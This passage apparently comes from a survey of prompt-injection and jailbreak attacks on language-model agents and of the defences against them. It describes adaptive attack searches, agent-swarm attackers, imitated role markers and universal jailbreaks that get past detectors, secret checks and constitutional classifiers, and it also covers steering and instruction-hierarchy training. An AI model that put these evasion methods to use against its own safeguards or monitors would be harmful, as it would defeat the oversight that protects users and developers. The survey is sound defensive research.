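The objection is stronger for feedback. The automated search could read the target's output, and when it attacked detectors it also received their confidence scores. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant sees none of this. They can practise on their own account, but the victim's inbox, tools and settings will differ. Kurakin and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 queries in 61% of scenarios when attacking agents could read its reasoning, compared with 73% when its reasoning was hidden.

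A success rate from such a test therefore does not predict how often real attacks will work. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computation to test whether a defence can be broken, not how much effort that takes. In their view, a defence that can be broken with a day's work on rented processors is not secure. It may still deter an attacker who has little to gain.

### When a search finds nothing

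A failed attack is weaker evidence about a defence than a successful one. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) tested RAISED, a training method that teaches an agent to act as if an injection were not there. It did very well on fixed tests. They then attacked it with PISmith, which trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning. For most combinations of model and defence, the attacker never earned any reward, but they did not treat this as proof of robustness.

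An attacker that never succeeds during training has nothing to learn from. RL-Hammer had this problem until its developers added an easier target. A success rate of zero could therefore mean that the defence is very strong or that the attacker's training never got started. Dhouib and colleagues write that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limit their claims to fixed attacks. They judged that a more informative test would require changing PISmith's procedure, and left that question open.

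The search for an attack also depends on chance, so a run that starts from a different random point or makes different early choices may find an attack that the last run missed. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* therefore reports Success@N, the share of cases in which at least one of N separate searches succeeds. Nasr and colleagues also saw large differences between runs and expect that repeating their search would raise its success rate considerably.

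A failed search becomes better evidence as the tester rules out the other explanations for it. A fair test of a defence should meet these conditions:

- The tester states the threat model, including the number of attempts.
- The attacker knows how the defence works and optimizes against the whole defended system.
- The same attacker, with the same budget, also attacks the undefended system. This shows that the attack can work and how much the defence adds.
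- More than one kind of attacker takes part, preferably including skilled people.
- Someone checks that the counted successes are real.
- The tester also measures utility.

An adaptive test can't cover attacks that nobody has thought of, so passing one doesn't prove that a defence is secure. But when determined attackers fail to break a defence, that result is far more informative than a low attack success rate on a fixed list of old attacks.

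### Success per attempt and success within k attempts

The number of attempts can change a result enormously. Suppose that each attempt has the same probability p of success, whatever happened before. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is then:

ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The lowest attack success rate in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena was 0.5% per attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker would succeed at least once in about 39% of scenarios after 100 attempts and in 98% after 800. A developer could then truthfully say that the model resists 99.5% of attacks or that it fails against almost every persistent attacker.

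Real attempts are not independent, which can make repeated attacks either less or more successful than independence would predict. Some scenarios are much harder than others. Suppose attempts succeed 10% of the time in 5% of scenarios and never in the rest. The average is again 0.5% per attempt, but ASR@100 is only 5%, and further attempts will not raise it. Repeating a failed text may also be futile if it failed for a lasting reason. But attackers learn, so their later attempts may be better than their early ones.

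A test by the security company Gray Swan shows how far off the formula can be. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates of strong injections against Claude Opus 4.5. The last column gives the formula's estimates, calculated from the success rate for one attempt.

| Attempts | Measured ASR@k | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
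| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The formula is nearly right for ten attempts and badly wrong for 100. Differences in difficulty between scenarios would explain this, since attacks succeed early in the easy scenarios and the hard ones remain. The formula therefore can't replace testing with the number of attempts that matters.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack other models in 21 scenarios. The attack success rate was 0–1% for the attacker's first message and 8.3–19.0% after 15 rounds, in which the attacker could study earlier responses. But 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would give a 14% chance of at least one success, so much of the increase may come from having more attempts. To measure what adaptation adds, a tester would have to compare 15 adaptive attempts with 15 independent ones. The same caution applies to any comparison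 between one stored attack and a search with hundreds of queries.

Unequal budgets can even reverse the ranking of attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared a method that keeps rewording a request with one that places it in a fictional story. On Vicuna-7B, the rewording method led by 32 percentage points when it could collect up to 25 responses per request and the story only one. When each could collect five, the story led by 50 points. (The researchers also cut the rewording method from five parallel searches to one, which may account for part of the change.)

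They also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B with no attack. The model refused every request when asked once. When they sent each request 100 times, with the usual random sampling of tokens, a language model applying StrongREJECT's scoring rules found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests.

More responses also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a model refuses every request, a judge that wrongly marks 1% of refusals as harmful will, over 100 independent responses per request, count 63% of the requests as successes. Even without this effect, the choice of judge can change how attacks rank. Attacks that translate a request into a rare language ranked first of eight methods when Nguyen and colleagues searched the answers for refusal phrases, but last under the StrongREJECT rules. Many of the answers had only translated the request back into English.

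It can also be unclear what a published rate counts as an attempt. In Success@N, one attempt is a complete search, which may involve hundreds of queries. Anthropic gives the adaptive attacker in its browser tests 100 attempts per environment, but it calculates ASR as a percentage of the attacks the model encounters. This per-attack rate may be far below the share of environments in which at least one attack succeeds.

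### A team of agents as the attacker

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the strongest automated test of recent models in November 2026. Their attacker consists of 16 agents in eight teams, and each team starts with a different strategy. The agents write injections, see how the target responds, post notes for one another and look up the best attempts so far. Each agent may query the target 20 times per scenario, for a total of 320 queries.

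Each of the 100 scenarios pairs a user's request with an unrelated action. An injection earns part of its score for getting the target to call the right tool and the rest for getting the details right, so the agents can tell when they are getting closer. The injection counts as a success only if nearly everything matches.

The table gives the share of scenarios in which the target resisted, so lower figures mean more successful attacks. (Resistance after k queries is 100% minus ASR@k.)

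| Target | 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 queries | 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | 4 Argon attacking, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The top row is the best illustration so far of why a failed search proves little. A tester using Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker would have given Gemini 4 Argon a perfect score. Replacing the attacking model exposed 13 vulnerable scenarios, and allowing 170 more queries exposed another 21. If the success rate per query were constant, the first 13 would imply a total of about 26, rather than 34. With only 100 scenarios, the difference could be chance, but we would also expect it if the agents learn as they go.

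The evidence is clearer that the swarm learns from one scenario to the next. In a separate experiment, it began with no stored strategies and attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash. The model resisted in 35% of scenarios when the swarm could not keep what it had discovered, and in 5% when it could. A real attacker would have this advantage, but a test that resets the attacker after each scenario will miss it.

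Two features of the design make the results overstate the risk to users. The target actions are harmless, and models tend to resist harmful ones more. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off the outer defences that Google places around its models, such as separate filters. In a smaller experiment with those defences on, they attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios, using a weaker attacking model and only 25 queries. The swarm succeeded in six scenarios, while an existing open-source attack succeeded in two. This experiment also changed the goals, attacker and query budget, so it doesn't show how much protection the outer defences give.

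The results for the three open-weight models are more conclusive. The models withstood 150 queries in at most 5% of scenarios, and even the weakest Gemini attacker succeeded in more than 90%. Anyone can download these models and build an agent without defences outside the model.

### System cards and hours of expert effort

Public tests give much more reassuring results. Kurakin and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from the Arena succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. However good those attacks were when people wrote them, they are now a fixed list. They also had harmful goals, so the attacker's ability to adapt doesn't fully explain the gap between this rate and the swarm's results.

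Some developers publish their own measurements in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites Anthropic's card as reporting that no attack on a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. In a broader test by Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. These are large improvements on Opus 4.5, where attacks succeeded in a third of cases after ten attempts, though the tests may not be the same. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2% for the same attacker in similar scenarios, and a stronger attacker could succeed more often.

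A model's robustness in one kind of work is a poor guide to its robustness in another, so a score averaged over both can be misleading. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

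Outsiders can rarely make such comparisons between companies. In June 2026, VentureBeat found that only Anthropic showed how attack success rates rose with the number of attempts. OpenAI gave one score for known attacks on its connectors, which link the model to outside services, and Google had published no injection test for Gemini 3.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, uses another measure of robustness, the time its specialists need to find a jailbreak. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months for some models. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak increased roughly 40-fold between model generations. The institute's team still jailbroke every system it tested.

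The percentage of systems broken would have stayed at 100% throughout, so it would not have shown this progress. The time needed to break a system also shows where a company has concentrated its protection. Davies gives 5 hours for requests about biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. General capability had little to do with resistance, since benchmark scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reports that the same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. That time was for one kind of request, so it isn't directly comparable to the time for a universal jailbreak.

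Hours are a rough unit because they depend on who is doing the work and how much that person has practiced on similar models. They also measure only the time it takes to discover a jailbreak. Once someone shares a universal jailbreak, others can use it within minutes until the company blocks it.

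## Defensive prompts and detectors

A developer who cannot retrain a model can still change the prompt, run a detector on the model's input or output, or adjust its activations. These defences don't change the weights, so a company can add them to a model it has licensed or downloaded. Nasr and colleagues attacked nine of them, and many of the results on adaptive attacks below come from their tests.

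### Prompts that mark or repeat trusted text

Spotlighting puts delimiters around part of the prompt and adds an instruction on how to treat that part. Nasr and colleagues describe it as marking the trusted text so that the model gives that text more attention. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, instead put the delimiters around the untrusted text and instruct the model to treat it as data. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, so that a legitimate instruction comes last.

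With these defences, AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded in as few as 1% of scenarios, but the adaptive search succeeded in at least 95% on three of the four models tested. The 1% is partly due to the model's training to resist injections, since the fixed attack succeeded on that model only 5% of the time even without spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting lowered the fixed attack's success rate from 30% to 28%.

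The table gives results for two of the models. "Tasks" is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it. The adaptive rates are per scenario, with up to 800 queries each. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, so the table omits that attack for that model.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks | Fixed ASR | Adaptive ASR | GPT-5 Mini: tasks | Adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
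| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 72% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 76% | 47% |
| Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 75% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 42% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 77% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 54% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 61% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 66% | 71% |

Nasr and colleagues conclude that defensive prompts add no robustness. Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini may be an exception, with an attack success rate of 47% compared with 75% without it, but each figure comes from a single search per scenario, and such searches vary a lot between runs. Their human competition also gave mixed results. In one scenario, spotlighting cut the share of successful attempts on Grok 4 from 10.9% to 2.7%, but on Gemini 2.5 Flash the share rose from 28.8% to 43.7%.

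Defensive prompts are cheap, but they can still do damage. Llama 3.3 70B completed 57% of ordinary tasks without spotlighting and 39% with it.

Robust prompt optimization (RPO) defends against jailbreaks by adding a piece of text to the prompt. Its developers generated attacks with existing methods, then used gradients to search for text that prevents harmful answers to them. The text is fixed after the search, so an attacker can design new attacks against it. On HarmBench requests, Nasr and colleagues got past RPO 98% of the time with a trained attacker and 96% of the time with a gradient search.

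### Trained detectors

Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks to label text as safe or hostile. Google's Model Armor does the same job, but its design is proprietary. When a detector flags a text as hostile, the software withholds the text or replaces the model's answer with a standard refusal.

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the adaptive search beat three of the four detectors in at least 90% of scenarios. It beat PIGuard, the most robust detector, in 71%, but the agent PIGuard protected completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, about half as many as without it. PIGuard might lose some of that robustness if a developer tuned it to reduce false alarms to a tolerable number. PromptGuard hardly interfered with ordinary tasks but rarely stopped even the fixed attack.

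*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) reports the same trade-off on open-weight models. With GLM-4.5-Air as the agent, PIGuard stopped all 180 fixed attacks but reduced the agent's ordinary performance by 42%. PromptGuard's second version did not reduce ordinary performance on gpt-oss-20b, and it cut the share of successful attacks from 48% to 21%. But the software deleted the entire message whenever the detector flagged one, including the information the user had asked for, so under attack the agent completed 31% of users' tasks with the detector and 55% without it.

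Detectors can also lack the information they need. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested web-browsing agents on hostile pages with ordinary-looking notices. The harmful destination appeared only in the page's code, where a detector that works from screenshots cannot find it. They tested 10 defence configurations for agents that use only screenshots and 11 for agents that also use the page's code, including detectors, defensive prompts and checks on each proposed action. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent finished the harmful action before any alarm. An attacker with up to ten rounds of feedback succeeded about 92% of the time on average in both groups.

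MINE, a filter for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, avoids the question of whether a text is hostile. It splits the retrieved text into short passages and keeps those that best fit the user's question and one another:

score = relevance to the question − α × spread among the passages kept

Both terms are computed from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each passage, and α sets the weight given to the spread. Injected text tends to be off topic, so the filter usually drops it along with other irrelevant material. *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) reports an ASR of at most 3.31% for fixed attacks hidden in documents of about 4,000 words, rising to 23.20% when the attacker knew the algorithm and its settings. That is much lower than the adaptive rates above, but answering questions from documents is easier to protect than running an agent, where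 the useful text may not resemble the request at all.

### Checks that rely on a secret

DataSentinel tests incoming text on a bait model, which it asks to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the model does not return the key, the text has probably changed what the model was doing, so DataSentinel flags the text. Its developers tuned the model against attacks optimized to evade it and reported almost no misses, even against GCG. Nasr and colleagues tested DataSentinel against an attacker that had to evade detection and also make the protected model do a different task. The attacker did both, and the protected model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

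MELON runs the agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarize what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the retrieved text, since the user's request was missing from the second run. The test depends on what the text causes, not how it is worded. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON stopped the fixed attack completely but reduced the agent's ordinary performance by about a fifth. The adaptive search still succeeded in 89% of scenarios.

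MELON was the hidden check mentioned earlier. The search usually got past it when the attacker didn't know about it, and nearly always did when the attacker had full knowledge of it. Keeping the check secret therefore helped only a little, and a developer who publishes the method or ships the code loses most of that benefit.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 message in 1,000 is hostile, and a detector flags 95% of hostile messages and 1% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 messages, 100 are hostile, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless messages. The share of alarms that are right is then:

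95 ÷ (95 + 999) = 8.7%

About 10 in every 11 alarms are false, although the detector flags only 1% of harmless messages. Catching every attack would barely help, because only 9.1% of alarms would then be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise the share of correct alarms to 49%.

This problem is easy to miss in test sets because attacks make up a far larger share of them than of real traffic. If half the messages were attacks, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

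False alarms are a bigger problem for agents, because one task may involve many texts. If an agent reads 20 harmless items and each has an independent 1% chance of setting off the detector, about 18% of tasks will have at least one false alarm. This may partly explain why some detectors in the table did so much harm to ordinary work.

What the software does after an alarm matters as much as the alarm rate. Blocking 999 harmless messages to stop 95 attacks may not be worthwhile, but sending all 1,094 to a second detector that needs more computation per message would add little computation overall. If the second detector had the same error rates and its errors were unrelated to the first one's, about 90 attacks and 10 harmless messages would remain flagged, so 90% of the final alarms would be right. However, about ten attacks would get through instead of five.

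### Classifiers trained on written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers detect one narrow and very serious kind of misuse: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers begin with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is allowed and what isn't. For example, it allows explaining school chemistry but not how to obtain restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then writes requests and answers for every category. Software varies them by translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques, and the developers tune classifiers on the result. When a new threat appears, they can change the rules and generate new training data.

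The first version had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The output classifier updated its score at every token, so the software could stop an answer partway through.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as one method that gets detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions in a set. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. The most successful participant got answers that matched the unguarded model's detail for six questions, across all their reports.

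That prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which no company could accept. A later version, whose rules covered only chemical weapons, did much better, adding 0.38 percentage points of refusals and 23.7% more computing. People often quote these figures alongside the 3,000 hours, which belong to the prototype. The later version blocked over 95% of a fixed set of new jailbreak attempts, which could not adapt to the defense, compared with 14% for the model alone. With the broader rules, the improved method refused about 1.7% of traffic.

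Anthropic then ran a public test with eight questions in February 2025. The Decoder (2025) quotes an estimate of 3,700 hours and a statement that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, but a team soon found one. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that four teams among the 339 participants won prizes. One passed every level with a universal jailbreak, one with a nearly universal jailbreak, and two with a separate jailbreak for each question or group of questions.

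Willison objected to the original goal because a jailbreak that answers only some of the questions also reveals a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues reply, in effect, that making a weapon takes many steps and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting one at all of ten independent steps is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. The argument is reasonable for novices, but it assumes that failing at one step doesn't change the odds at the next and that attackers can't find the missing answers in textbooks. It is much weaker for someone with training who is stuck on a single step.

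In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a successor to the original Constitutional Classifiers. Its classifier judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because some answers look harmless on their own. This caught more attacks but needed 50% more computing than the first design, so they added a first stage that uses less computing and passes suspicious exchanges on to the more demanding one.

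In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the values that the protected model is computing anyway. A probe on a typical mid-sized model needs roughly a twenty-thousandth of the arithmetic of even a small separate classifier. During training, the developers averaged its score over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd token would not cause a false alarm. For the 5.5% of traffic that the probe passes on, the system combines two scores:

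final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

The combination did better than two separate classifiers together, probably because the probe and the classifier make less similar mistakes.

In the table, a serious weakness is an attack that got the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The computing column shows how much extra computation each system needs relative to the first design.

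| System | Serious weaknesses found | Extra computing | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

This greatly reduces the extra computing required, which Anthropic puts at about 1% for the final version. A refusal rate of 0.05% also means that the false-alarm rate cannot be much higher than 0.05%, which is one-twentieth of the rate for the detector in the example above.

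The evidence of greater robustness is weaker. People made 198,000 attempts to break the final version over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness. At the first design's rate, that many attempts would have exposed about four, so finding only one could easily be luck. None of these participants found a universal jailbreak, but experts working outside the bounty programme used automated tools and substantial effort to find some for the two-stage system without the probe.

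Later attacks confirm that such classifiers can be beaten. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) used a fully automated search to produce universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested the same kind of attack on three Claude models with 25 harmful biology requests. Between 92% and 100% of the exchanges got past the latest classifier then in use. The models lost less than 5% of their capability, so the jailbreak tax offers little protection in this case.

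The search for a jailbreak triggered many flags before it succeeded, so Davies and colleagues recommend looking for patterns across requests as well as judging each one. A company that notices hundreds of flagged requests from one account can close the account before the search finishes. The tests of finished jailbreaks do not take this into account.

### Reading and steering internal values

A detector that stops every injection it finds will also stop tasks that were in no danger, because modern models ignore many injections. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, try to separate the two cases before the model writes anything. Their method uses the model's attention weights. A model computes these in many parallel attention heads, and for each head the method calculates:

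ratio = attention to instructions ÷ (attention to instructions + attention to data)

One linear probe uses these ratios to predict whether the text contains an injection, and another predicts whether the model would follow it. The system refuses only if both predictions are positive. Qin and colleagues report nearly perfect detection and far fewer needless refusals on six open-weight models. However, if the second probe wrongly predicts that the model would not follow an injection, the system lets it through even when the first probe has detected it.

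CounterSteer does away with the alarm. Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, compared pairs of cases that differed in whether the model followed an embedded instruction. The average difference in internal values gives a direction, roughly the one in which the values move when the model takes a text as an instruction. While the model reads, the software pushes every token of every tool result the other way:

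new values = old values − strength × typical spread × direction

It then rescales the new values to their original overall size. The defence needs no second model and adds almost no delay, but the developer must have the weights and know which tokens came from tools.

Russinovich looked for a direction that distinguishes followed from ignored injections, and also required that subtracting it make a model follow fewer injections and that adding it make the model follow more. The extra tests were needed because one candidate separated the two groups cleanly, yet steering along it left the attack success rate at 30%. Four of the five models passed both tests. The fifth already followed every injection in the test, so adding the direction could not increase the rate.

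On AgentDojo, steering reduced the attack success rate from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9%, depending on the model, while the agents kept 93–100% of their ordinary performance. In a direct comparison on gpt-oss-20b, 9% of attacks succeeded with CounterSteer, 21% with PromptGuard 2, 32% with sandwiching and 42% with spotlighting. PIGuard reduced the rate to 1%, but the agent kept only 58% of its ordinary performance, compared with 91% for CounterSteer.

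An adaptive attacker that revised its injections over six rounds succeeded 67% of the time against the undefended gpt-oss-20b and 17.5% of the time against the steered one. On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the rates were 73% and 19%. A white-box attacker who knew the exact steering direction and strength succeeded in only 2 of 52 cases, but its optimized strings did no better than plain injections on the undefended model, so this is weak evidence for the defense. Six rounds is also few compared with the agent swarm's 320 queries, and the two largest models were not tested against adaptive attacks.

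Russinovich reports that the main remaining gap is parameter manipulation, in which the agent calls the tool the user wanted but with a detail the attacker chose, such as a different account number. The attacker tried 24 wordings for each of 18 cases and succeeded in 13 cases with steering and all 18 without it. When the attacker wanted a different tool call, the attack succeeded in only 3 of 18 cases. Probes could hardly predict the manipulated detail from the model's internal values while the model read the injected text, but they could once it was writing that detail. Steering at that later point did not help.

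The other gap is delegated authority, as when a user tells an agent to do what a document says. Steering is not meant to stop the agent from following the document's instructions then. On gpt-oss-20b, all the attacks that still succeeded on AgentDojo were of this kind. The software also steers only tool results, so it does not protect against instructions in text that a user pastes into a message.

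Steering can make the model worse at using what it reads. When Russinovich put test questions inside a tool result, steering lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 10.8 points and its success at following detailed formatting instructions by 15.2 points. It did not affect performance on school mathematics.

### Detectors as one layer

Most companies would combine several defences. Bayoumi and colleagues tested a two-layer combination against jailbreaks on two small open-weight models. The first layer wraps the user's message in delimiters and adds a reminder to refuse harmful requests. In the second, the same model checks its answer in a fresh context, without the user's message, and the software withholds the answer if the model classifies it as harmful.

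The table covers 300 HarmBench requests. The fixed rates are based on one attempt per request, and the adaptive rates are the share of requests for which at least one of up to ten attempts succeeded. The false refusal rate is the share of 250 harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that the system declined, so it is much higher than it would be in ordinary use.

| Defence | Qwen2.5 7B: fixed | Adaptive | False refusals | Llama 3.1 8B: fixed | Adaptive | False refusals |
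|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% | 21.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% |
| Reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% | 8.0% | 16.3% | 22.8% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% | 7.0% | 31.3% | 13.6% |
| Both layers | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% | 4.0% | 11.7% | 25.6% |

On Llama, the fixed test showed no clear difference between the reminder and spotlighting, but the adaptive attacker succeeded almost twice as often against spotlighting as against the reminder. Much of the increase over the fixed test came from having more attempts. On 100 sampled requests to Qwen, an attacker that never saw the replies beat the layered defence on 41, and one that read them beat it on 48.

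On Qwen, most of the improvement over spotlighting came from the check on the answer. The first layer alone would have let 18.3% of the fixed attacks through, hardly fewer than spotlighting by itself, and the check cut this to 9.7%. The check also caused only 16 of the 49 false refusals. A second layer helps most when it fails on different requests from the first, which is more likely with the check because the attacker's text is no longer in the model's input. The failures of defensive prompts overlap more. Of the requests that got past spotlighting on Qwen, 73% also got past the reminder, compared with about 60% if the failures were unrelated.

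Adding a layer can weaken a defence. In an earlier version of this one, a classifier chose which messages needed protection, so that harmless requests would be left alone. It wrongly judged 116 of the 300 harmful requests safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Any system that starts with a low-compute screen has this weakness, including Anthropic's two-stage classifiers, whose developers set the first stage to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

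Detectors make the most sense as one layer of defense for a hosted chatbot, where they can block a copied jailbreak before anyone retrains the model. People who write their own jailbreaks have to make repeated attempts, and each attempt the detector flags gives the provider another chance to notice them.

The case for detectors is weaker when the provider cannot observe the attacker's attempts. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can switch the detector off. Someone who plants an injection on a web page can first test it against their own copy of the agent, so the first injection that reaches the victim's detector may already be able to evade it.

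## Training models to resist hostile instructions

Detectors and defensive prompts don't change the model's weights, so the model itself is no better at resisting an attack that gets past them. Developers can also train the model on attacks and reward it for the behaviour they want. For a jailbreak, that behaviour is usually a refusal. Indirect injection is harder, as He, Wang and colleagues point out in *PIPETTE* (2026), because the user is honest and may need the information around the injection. The agent has to ignore the hostile instruction and still finish the user's task.

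### The instruction hierarchy as a training target

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Wallace and colleagues, introduced the idea of training a model to rank its sources. They compared a language model to an operating system that runs every program, including a stranger's, with full privileges. Real operating systems give programs different levels of privilege, and they proposed doing the same for messages, with system messages highest, then user messages, then tool output. Wallace and colleagues generated synthetic conflicts between messages and used them to tune GPT-3.5, first on example answers and then with RLHF, according to the summary in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026).

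In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) built a set of instruction conflicts for reinforcement learning. According to *GPT-Red*, which extends the set, each example is a conversation with an instruction in a high-priority message and an empty slot in a lower-priority one. An attacking model fills the slot with text meant to make the trained model break the instruction. In one kind of example, the developer gives the model a secret PIN that it must never reveal. A short program then checks the answer, so no language model has to judge whether the rule was broken. Guo and colleagues generated new attacks as training went on.

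This kind of training can go wrong in several ways. A model may break a rule only because it is bad at following that rule, so the failure is not evidence of how it ranks the sources of its instructions. Some conflicts between instructions are ambiguous. In an example from *GPT-Red*, the system prompt bans symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asks for a reply in Chinese. The grading program counts the reply as a violation, though many people would not. A model can also earn rewards by refusing almost anything that a lower-priority message asks for.

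Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on their dataset, and its average robustness score across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Some of those benchmarks used human attackers or attacks unlike those in training. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. They also report that the model became more helpful on general safety tests, so it probably hadn't just learned to refuse. It reached the maximum score on an internal test of prompt injections against agents, but that test used a fixed set of attacks.

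OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b was also trained to follow the hierarchy, but an adaptive attack by He and colleagues succeeded in 92.5% of 40 AgentDojo scenarios. The attack used an evolutionary search of up to 248 attempts per scenario, with an attacking model of only 4 billion parameters. The result shows that the training was far from enough, but not how much it helped, because there is no version of gpt-oss-20b without the training to compare it with.

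Hierarchy training also makes message labels more valuable to an attacker. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that a model trained to give privileged text more influence will do so whenever text carries a privileged label, even if the text should not have that label. An attacker who cannot get the real label can imitate it. In He and colleagues' fixed tests on Qwen3-4B, injections with imitation role markers succeeded in 46.2% of 420 cases, compared with 25.2% for injections that plainly told the model to ignore its earlier instructions.

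Tests of the hierarchy have become more complicated than the training. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) describes two benchmarks. IHEval covers single requests, longer conversations and safety rules, and the other tests agents with up to 12 levels of priority. The multi-level paper from June 2026 found no published training method that covered more than three or four levels.

### StruQ and Meta-SecAlign

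A narrower goal is to teach the model that one part of its input contains only data. StruQ (2024) puts untrusted material in a separate message type, then applies ordinary instruction tuning to inputs where the data contains an extra instruction and the example answer ignores it. For instance, the trusted prompt might ask for a summary of a review that includes a request for a poem, and the example answer would be the summary.

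Meta-SecAlign, a successor from 2025, uses preference training, so the model also learns what not to write. According to Chen and colleagues, its developers made each training pair by taking an ordinary instruction with accompanying data and inserting a second instruction from elsewhere in the dataset at the start or end of the data. The original model's answer to the first instruction became the preferred response and its answer to the inserted instruction became the rejected one, so no person had to label anything.

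The training method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones without needing a separate reward model. For each pair, it computes a margin and turns it into a loss:

margin = β × log[π_θ(y_w | x_inj) ÷ π_undef(y_w | x_inj)] − β × log[π_θ(y_l | x_inj) ÷ π_undef(y_l | x_inj)]

loss = −log σ(margin)

- x_inj is the input with the injection in it.
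- y_w is the preferred response ("w" for winning) and y_l the rejected one ("l" for losing).
- π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives a response, and θ stands for its weights.
- π_undef is the probability that the original, undefended model gives it. This model's weights stay frozen.
- β sets how strongly the training holds the model to the original one.
- σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5.

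The loss falls as the margin grows. The margin grows when the model in training gives more probability to the preferred response, or less to the rejected one, than the original model did.

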